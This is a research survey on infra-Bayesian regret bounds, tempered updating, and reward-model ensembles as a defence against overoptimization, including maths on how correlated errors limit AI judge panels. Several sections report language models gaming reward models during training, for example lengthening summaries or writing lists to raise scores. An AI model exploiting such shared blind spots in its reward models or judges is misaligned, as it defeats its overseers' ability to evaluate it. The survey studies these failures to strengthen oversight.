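Here V\* is the highest lower expectation of any arm under the true hypothesis, so Kosoy compares the agent with a planner who knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do within it. For the traffic lights, regret grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of days roughly halves the average daily shortfall.

This is a modest benchmark. Suppose the best light settings guarantee a score of 0.6 however people split their trips, while other settings would have scored 0.9 with the trips people actually made. A controller that scores 0.6 still has no regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out a partial remedy in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all the true ones does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. If the list also contains a true hypothesis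 about how people split their trips, and that hypothesis guarantees 0.8, the controller has to approach 0.8 to keep its regret low.

They chose this benchmark over the usual one, the best action in hindsight, because an earlier result they cite shows that regret against the usual benchmark grows exponentially with the number of steps in some multi-step problems. For problems with S states and A actions, played over T episodes of H steps each, they proved that regret against their own benchmark grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For large T, this improves on an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3).

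Appel and Kosoy did not address how long the calculations would take. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case that can be solved in polynomial time with regret of about √T. In this case, each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another. The reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. An additional condition prevents the solutions of these equations from only just touching the edge of the outcome ball. Kosoy and Pathak first reached T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T.

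Their learner keeps a region of arm and outcome combinations it considers possible. It prefers the arm with the best worst case, penalising outcomes by how far they lie outside the region, and expands the region when the average outcome falls too far outside. The region starts small, so the learner at first underestimates what can go wrong and corrects itself after bad results. This is efficient when every round starts afresh and no single loss is too large. It would be dangerous for a robot whose first mistake could be irreversible, and regret bounds of this kind don't protect against that.

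Kosoy and Pathak proved that the problem becomes NP-hard in slightly more general cases, where the outcomes form a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle) instead of a ball, or the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). They also found a case where learning is computationally hard even though choosing the best arm is easy once the agent knows the true hypothesis. A real-world agent would therefore need hypotheses with a special structure that keeps the computation tractable, or approximations that these theorems do not cover.

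### A first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. An infradistribution can have infinitely many members, but the agent needs to store only its corners, because one of them always gives the lowest value and updating creates no new ones. In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a list, follows the policy with the highest, and updates its beliefs. When the infradistribution had only one member, the agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

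Aryal and colleagues first test worst-case planning on a choice between two arms. One pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every step. The worst-case agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it gives up 0.3 per round, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm could give up 0.5. This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods, because the Bayesian agents they chose for comparison were certain that the probabilities lay at one corner of the range. As they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

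In the second, harder test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a penalty of 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but plans for the worst case about whether the world is risky.

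| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior in mostly risky worlds and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it pulls the worse arm almost every time. The Bayesian loses 1,000 in 1.5% of those runs, an average of about 15 per run, but still does better on average than the infra-Bayesian agent.

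In this test, both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, and the Bayesian failed because its prior was wrong. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the truth is missing. Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing $1. The agent chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy, but it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. All their problems have a handful of outcomes and no states that carry over between steps. They leave larger problems and plans with several steps to future work.

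### Unknown rewards and misread people

These theorems protect an agent that is wrong about the world but knows its goal. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the agent calculates its reward from its action and what it then observes. Kosoy and Pathak likewise give their learner the reward function. The dessert robot has no reward function because it sees which flavour its owner takes but not how much the owner enjoys it. It could not carry out the update, because it cannot calculate the offset, which is an amount of reward.

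Designers could treat the owner's taste as one more unknown fact about the world, making the reward a known function of the dessert and the taste. This does not solve the problem if nothing the robot observes depends on the taste. If "prefers vanilla" and "prefers chocolate" are separate hypotheses, they form a pair of opposite rewards like the one in Turner's theorem, so no policy does well under both. If a single hypothesis does not specify the taste, the robot can have zero regret, but only because the benchmark is then no higher than what the robot could earn by flipping a coin.

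The robot therefore needs evidence that depends on the taste, and a human model that says how. Partial hypotheses could be valuable here, because the model would not have to be complete. It might say that the owner, when asked, names their true favourite at least 80% of the time, and say nothing about what they take from the freezer. A robot with this model would draw no conclusion from the twenty visits that misled the Bayesian robot. It would have to ask. Over many answers, it could tell the two tastes apart, since a vanilla lover would say "chocolate" at most 20% of the time. (Asking is not automatic, because an agent with a credal set sometimes prefers to avoid free information.)

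But the robot cannot derive the 80% floor from behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. If the owner is embarrassed about liking chocolate and usually says "vanilla", the model is false and the robot learns the wrong taste. If the designers also leave the owner's answers completely open, the model is certainly true, but the robot learns nothing from the answers.

None of these papers gives a regret bound for a reward that the agent never observes, or for a human model that is only partly specified. Kosoy has outlined a proposal, PreDCA, in which an AI would use an extension of infra-Bayesianism to identify which programs are agents and work out their utility functions. PreDCA addresses the missing step but has not been tested. Infra-Bayesianism gives value learning a good way to write down partial knowledge of people, but it still lacks the proofs that would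 make it useful.

### Tempering the evidence

A milder repair keeps ordinary probabilities and makes the agent learn more slowly. Tempered Bayesian updating raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(θ) × P(c | θ)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent ignores the evidence. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, the source of the earlier coin-flip example, proposes a "safe" version that chooses η based on how well each value would have predicted successive observations.

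With η fixed at 0.1, the dessert robot's odds on vanilla after twenty visits are about 40 to 1 instead of 10¹⁶ to 1. Asking before it serves vanilla then appears to gain about 0.025 per evening, which could outweigh a small penalty for asking. The change affects one line of the calculation and may be worthwhile.

However, tempering does not change which hypothesis the evidence favours. After two hundred visits with the same habit, the odds are back at 10¹⁶ to 1. The robot also tempers the owner's objections, so it would still take eight statements of "I prefer chocolate" to cancel the first twenty visits.

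## Do ensembles of reward models protect against a wrong reward?

Tempering works on probabilities, but a typical reward model gives only a score. That score may be based on thousands of similar comparisons or on a guess. Developers can get a rough idea of which it is by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. If four models score an answer highly and a fifth scores it very low, the high scores may be a mistake.

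Combining the scores of several reward models can protect against mistakes that only some of the models make. Most experiments from 2023 to 2026 found that it helps, but some mistakes appear in every model, and it does not remove those.

### How an ensemble combines its scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. Overoptimization means pushing a learned reward so far that its score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Their ensembles usually have five members, all trained from the same pretrained language model on the same comparisons. The members differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

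They compared three ways of turning the members' scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Variance rule:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

Taking the mean of the members' rewards is the least cautious way to combine them. If one member wrongly gives a bad answer 10 and four others give it 0, the answer still gets 2, and a policy can get that reward by producing similar answers. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overestimate the answer, but it also gives a good answer a low reward if a single member wrongly scores it low.

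The minimum and the variance rule also need the members' scores to have a common zero point, which preference data do not supply. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to a member's scores for every answer to a prompt would not change how well it fits the data. Suppose one member scores two answers 6 and 5, while another scores them 1 and 2. The minimum is the second member's score for both answers, just because its scale starts lower. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

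### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one worst-case problem. Let p be the distribution of possible scores r for an answer. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal weight. An imaginary opponent replaces p with another distribution q to make the expected score low, but pays a price for moving away from p. The opponent minimises:

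E_q[r] + β × KL(q‖p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β (unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann formula) sets how heavily it is penalized. This is a softer version of the credal set, because the opponent may choose any distribution over the members' scores but incurs a larger penalty for more distant ones.

To solve the problem, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting q\* into the expression above turns it into:

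−β log Z + β × KL(q‖q\*)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q\*. The opponent therefore chooses q\*, and the answer's reward becomes:

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the term for the lowest score outweighs all the others, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the formula gives approximately the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The approximation is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

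Suppose eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble score an answer 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 1, the average of exp(−r) is 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 2.718 ≈ 0.838, and the negative logarithm of that average is about 0.18.

| β | Formula | Variance rule | Opponent's weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 23% |
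| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 65% |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 | 93% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 | almost 100% |

When β is below 0.2, the variance rule scores the answer below −1, which is lower than any member's score. An answer that all ten members score −1 has no variance, so its score stays at −1. At β = 0.1, the variance rule therefore ranks an answer that all ten members rate as bad above one that eight of them rate as good.

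Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five members.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. Coste and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 in some runs, which would make λ 50 under this suggestion, but in one of those experiments they set λ to 0.1. Hahami and colleagues accept that β and the penalty strength need not match, and say that a tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. Their formula shows what each rule assumes, but they report no experiments, so it doesn't establish how cautious a developer should be.

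Uncertainty by itself doesn't call for caution either. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem leads to +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it. At β = 1, the answer in the example would score 0.81, more than the mean. Developers choose the cautious version because they expect training to favor answers that the reward model overrates.

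### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues needed to know when a rising score stopped reflecting better answers, and collecting enough human judgements to find out is expensive. They adopted a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train the members, and later graded the answers that the ensemble rated highly. Human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

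The simplest test was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under the minimum or the variance rule, but they did see it under the mean when the labels were noisy. They summarise the improvement over a single reward model as up to 70%, though their detailed results show about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

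Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The minimum and the variance rule reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

With noisy labels, the members' disagreement, measured by the variance between them, grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. This is good evidence that a policy drifts towards answers on which the members disagree, and that penalising disagreement reduces this drift. Ensembles of four or five members performed similarly, so adding many more would probably help little.

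The experiment treats the gold model's preferences as the truth, so it cannot reveal errors in the gold model itself. If the gold model overrates long answers, the members learn to overrate them too, and the resulting long answers count as a success. The flipped labels were also random, so they did not bias the members in any consistent direction. The dessert robot's owner does err in a consistent direction, and every member that learned from the owner's choices would come to favour vanilla.

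### Different pretraining, and the hacks that survived

The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested were more varied. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

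The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and writing summaries that stay true to the source. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from real human preferences, and those for the third learned to predict whether one text follows from another.

Ordinary tests barely distinguished the 25 models. On the Reddit task, the largest models predicted about 71% of held-out human preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both preference tasks. Models that shared their pretraining were more alike and tended to overrate the same answers.

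Ensembles worked better when their members differed more. When a single reward model chose summaries by best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original model's in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller models on this task.

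Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained language models wrote. They found five patterns that raised the score without improving the answers, and the ensembles whose members had different pretraining prevented none of them.

| Task | What changed during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful replies | The share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data |
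| Reddit summaries | Summaries became twice as long |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence shared with the post doubled |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| Factual summaries | Summaries left out more of the numbers |

People had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this preference. In the third task, all the reward models favoured summaries that say very little, because these are unlikely to say anything false, so ensembles helped little. In such cases, the members make the same errors far from their training data, so disagreement between them can't be used to detect the errors.

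The evaluation had a similar weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and the other was a general language model not trained on that data. The general language model detected more cases where further training made the answers worse. This strengthens the worry about gold models, since a judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can miss the ensemble's mistakes.

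### Training on the worst of several scores

Later methods tried to keep the protection of taking the minimum while being less pessimistic. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses five scoring heads that share one 8-billion-parameter model. Each head gives a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The training objective combines the most confident head's score with the worst case over all five. With a 40% weight on the most confident head, the trained model's average accuracy on a set of benchmarks after 800 steps was 2.42% higher than with standard training. With a 60% weight, it was 2.03% higher. Averaging the five heads' scores instead tended to make the model worse late in training.

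Part of this benefit may come from changing the model less. Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers. Training on one random score damaged the model most, training on the minimum of several damaged it less, and giving every answer the same score damaged it least. The minimum of several random numbers varies less than a single one, so training on it changes the model less. This helps when a reward model is poor, but it does not mean that the minimum identifies better answers. The benchmarks also mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, so the results may reflect how well the model kept its old skills more than how well it learned what people want.

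### Collecting fresh preferences

Another option is to collect new judgements on the optimized model's answers. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept retraining the reward model in this way. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of such retraining, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized the language model again.

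In the first round, training for long enough led to severe overoptimization. Later rounds produced much less of it, but the gains leveled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The most reliable method was to train each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds and restart the language model from its original version. A language model that had already overoptimized was hard to fix with further training.

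Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds into an ensemble. With 70 million parameters per reward model, the mean of their scores was not significantly better than the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and nearly matched the results from pooling all the data. For small reward models, then, new evidence about the disputed answers helped more than a better way of combining earlier reward models. New preferences could also correct a mistake that every member of the ensemble shares, unless the people giving them make it too.

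### Ensembles without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the change in an answer's probability serves as an implicit reward. DPO can overoptimize too. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that the model's answers improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse.

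The PEPO method splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one member on each. To save memory, the members share a language model and differ only in a small set of added weights. When the system writes an answer, it takes the lowest probability any member gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and rescales these to sum to one. A token therefore stays unlikely if any member gives it a very low probability.

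On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a judge preferred PEPO's answers to the original model's 76.1% of the time, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Two or three ensemble members were enough to stop the late decline, and adding more could make the results worse because each member then learned from less data.

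Barla and colleagues also proved that, when the prompts and answers form finite lists, PEPO can compete with a good policy if the data cover the answers that policy would give, even if they hardly cover the bad ones. Ordinary DPO may need data on both good and bad answers, since it can learn to favor a bad answer that happens to look good in a few comparisons.

The proof requires many more members than the experiments used. With 1,000 prompts, 100 possible answers to each and a 5% chance of failure, its formula gives 67 members. The proof also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it covers mistakes from too few comparisons but not mistakes from a wrong model of the people who made the comparisons.

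### Five judges against one

If ensembles work because of caution, the minimum and the variance rule should beat the plain mean. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, where a program can check each answer and no gold model is needed. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five reward models scored them. The researchers tried every combination of the reward models and compared six rules for choosing an answer.

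Using the mean of the five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The mean also did better than the best single judge, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

No rule clearly beat the mean. On the 120 test problems, the mean chose a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement, and a set of weights based on how the judges' errors vary together each did so 13 times. All four rules chose a wrong answer on most of the 44 problems that had at least one correct answer among the 32.

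The ensemble reduced inflated scores more than it improved the choices. Adding judges clearly reduced how far the winning answer's score exceeded its true quality. A developer who looked only at this gap could overestimate how much of the problem the ensemble had solved.

The audit used one task and a 360-million-parameter language model that gets only about 3% of its answers right, so it is too small to show that the rules are equally good. But its result is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the mean is hard to beat, and it gives developers little reason to expect much from a cleverer rule alone. Coste and colleagues' results still favour the cautious rules when labels are noisy and the optimization is strong.

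### What is known about larger models

The largest language model trained in these experiments had 34 billion parameters. Barla and colleagues used it for a further test of PEPO and report that PEPO performed well, but they used a single random seed. Afrin and Shihab caution against assuming that their own findings hold for models as large as those leading companies build.

The trends at smaller sizes are mixed. Coste and colleagues still saw gains from ensembles of reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, and Wolf and colleagues' ensembles improved as the reward models grew. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrated the same answers at every size tested. If this continues at larger sizes, variety in pretraining will be both the most useful kind and the most expensive, because a developer would have to pretrain several large models just to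 check them against one another.

Combining existing models from different developers would be cheaper. Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four judges from three model families reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured error against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge makes the four look more alike than they are.

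## Why do errors shared by every member survive an ensemble?

Averaging cancels mistakes only when they differ. If every member of an ensemble overrates an answer by the same amount, so does their average. Afrin and Shihab worked out how much error remains after averaging, and how much harm that error can do when a system searches for the highest score.

### Shared and separate error

Suppose J reward models score answers to a prompt on a common scale. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the error of member *j* has two parts:

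eⱼ = c + uⱼ

All members share the part c, while uⱼ belongs to member *j* alone. Both vary from answer to answer and average to zero over the answers the language model might write. If every member overrates lists, for example, c is positive for lists and negative for other answers.

Let σ² be the variance of each member's error, and ρ the average correlation between two members' errors. If the separate parts are independent of c and of one another, ρ is the share of σ² that comes from c. The variance of the average error is the sum of J² variances and covariances, divided by J². J of these terms equal σ², and the other J(J − 1) average ρσ², so:

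variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With independent errors, this would be σ²/J. An ensemble with correlated errors is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent members:

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.67, independent members. As the number of members J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at this correlation it never exceeds 2.

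| Correlation ρ | Five members count as | Twenty members count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

Afrin and Shihab's four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number above 1.8.

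### What disagreement measures

An ensemble's disagreement is the variance of its members' scores around their mean. True quality and shared error move every score by the same amount, so neither affects disagreement. For J members whose errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, disagreement averages σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. Adding the variance of the average error gives σ², the variance of a single member's error. Disagreement therefore measures the error that averaging removes and gives no information about the error that remains.

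Two ensembles each have five members, and each member's error has variance σ² = 1. In the first, the errors are independent, so disagreement is 0.8 and the average has an error variance of 0.2. In the second, the errors have a correlation of 0.9, which lowers disagreement to 0.08 but raises the error variance of the average to 0.92, so the ensemble whose members agree more is less reliable.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement between ensemble members predicts error. They fine-tuned all the members from the same pretrained language model to compare summaries. So that the correct answers were known, they used labels from another reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains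 about 13% of the variation in error.

Disagreement between members also didn't help identify which comparisons were worth asking people about. Gleave and Irving used it to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, and the ensemble did no better than with a random selection. They tested only summarisation, where a random selection may already be hard to beat. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and they suggest that ensembles of thousands might work. Adding members would give a more precise measure of the errors that differ between them, but it still wouldn't reveal an error they all share.

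### Shared error can pass for quality

Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can detect shared error. Each member's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus that member's error. Let *h* be any quantity that varies between answers and averages zero. Adding *h* to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error changes none of the scores, nor any statistic calculated from them.

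Suppose every member gives a list 7 and a plain paragraph 5. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | List | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Score from every member | 7 | 5 |
| True quality, if the members are right | 7 | 5 |
| True quality, if they share an error of +2 for the list and −2 for the paragraph | 5 | 7 |

People prefer the list in one case and the paragraph in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour has the same form, with a person's values and mistakes in place of quality and error. Separating quality from error, or values from mistakes, requires additional information or assumptions.

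Logic can sometimes supply the assumption needed to detect a shared error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models about claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this check can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

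After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors. They warn that a model trained to be consistent would rarely contradict itself, so this test would miss almost all its errors. An ordinary reward model is an extreme case because it gives each answer one number, so it can never prefer A to B and also B to A, however wrong its preferences are.

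### What a search can exploit

Even a modest shared error can matter when a system searches for high scores. When an ensemble picks the best of K answers by its average score, the winner will often be one that it overrates. Let v be the variance of the average error. Afrin and Shihab proved that, apart from any constant offset in the scores:

average overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v log K)

The logarithm is the natural one. To derive the bound, let λ be any positive number. The exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, each of these K exponentials averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ to √(2 log K / v) minimizes this and gives the bound.

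The loss of true quality can be up to twice as large, because the ensemble may overrate the answer it picks and underrate the best one.

With σ² = 1, the bound on overstatement is:

| Ensemble | 16 answers | 256 answers | 65,536 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 2.35 | 3.33 | 4.71 |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.65 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
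| Five independent members | 1.05 | 1.49 | 2.11 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of answers searched, only doubling between 16 and 65,536. But an ensemble of unlimited members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 has the same bound on 256 answers as a single member has on 16. A developer who searches many more answers because they have an ensemble can easily lose the protection it added.

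These figures are upper limits. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The condition on large errors is the weak point, because a rare kind of answer that every member greatly overrates would violate it, and a small sample might not include any such answers.

The bound also assumes that the answers come from a known distribution. It still holds if the search adapts, as long as the condition on errors holds at each step given everything seen so far. Training a language model against the ensemble can break this condition by moving the model's answers far from the reward models' training data, where Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members make the same errors. The correlation between members' errors measured on ordinary answers may therefore be lower than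 the correlation on the answers that training produces.

### How correlated are real evaluators?

Most of the measurements come from panels of language models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

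All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Difficult questions explain only a small part of this, since the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. By a rougher estimate, ten people's answers to the same kinds of question were equivalent to four to six independent votes.

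Kohli also tested the panel on choosing the better of two answers, which is closer to what reward models do. The panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges and chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) and *RoPoLL* (2026) report similar dependence, the first among 21 combinations of models and prompts used to check product labels, and the second among 13 judges compared on three sets of rated answers.

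| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, nine judges, choosing answers | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *RoPoLL*, 13 judges, two datasets | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| *RoPoLL*, 13 judges, third dataset | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

More accurate models seem to make more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% on the other, compared with 13%. Errors were more similar among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025),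 in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

Average correlation can still understate the risk that every member fails at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. All three may be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot, in general, determine how often all members fail together. All 67 models in Chen's study failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate their pairwise correlations predicted. That is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

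Agreement among models is much better evidence that an answer is correct when their wrong answers tend to differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four independently trained models solve each problem separately and used their most common answer to choose among candidate solutions. On one set of competition problems, this method chose correctly 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among repeated attempts by one model. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on two small sets of competition problems, but they did on 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad test with ten options each.

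Reward models probably resemble the multiple-choice case more closely. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, but a score can only be too high or too low, so errors are more likely to coincide. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

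### Making the members differ

Combining reward models with different pretraining removes some shared errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, favoured "Freedom". The two families also differed more broadly in how they scored words about achievement and words about relationships, and this difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. The members of an ensemble built on one family would share that family's leaning, while the members of a mixed ensemble would at least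 disagree about it.

Mixing model families may help only a little, however. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity to measure how often two models both accept a false claim. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose slightly.

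Making models more accurate can reduce shared errors more than making their errors less correlated. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering *p* to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

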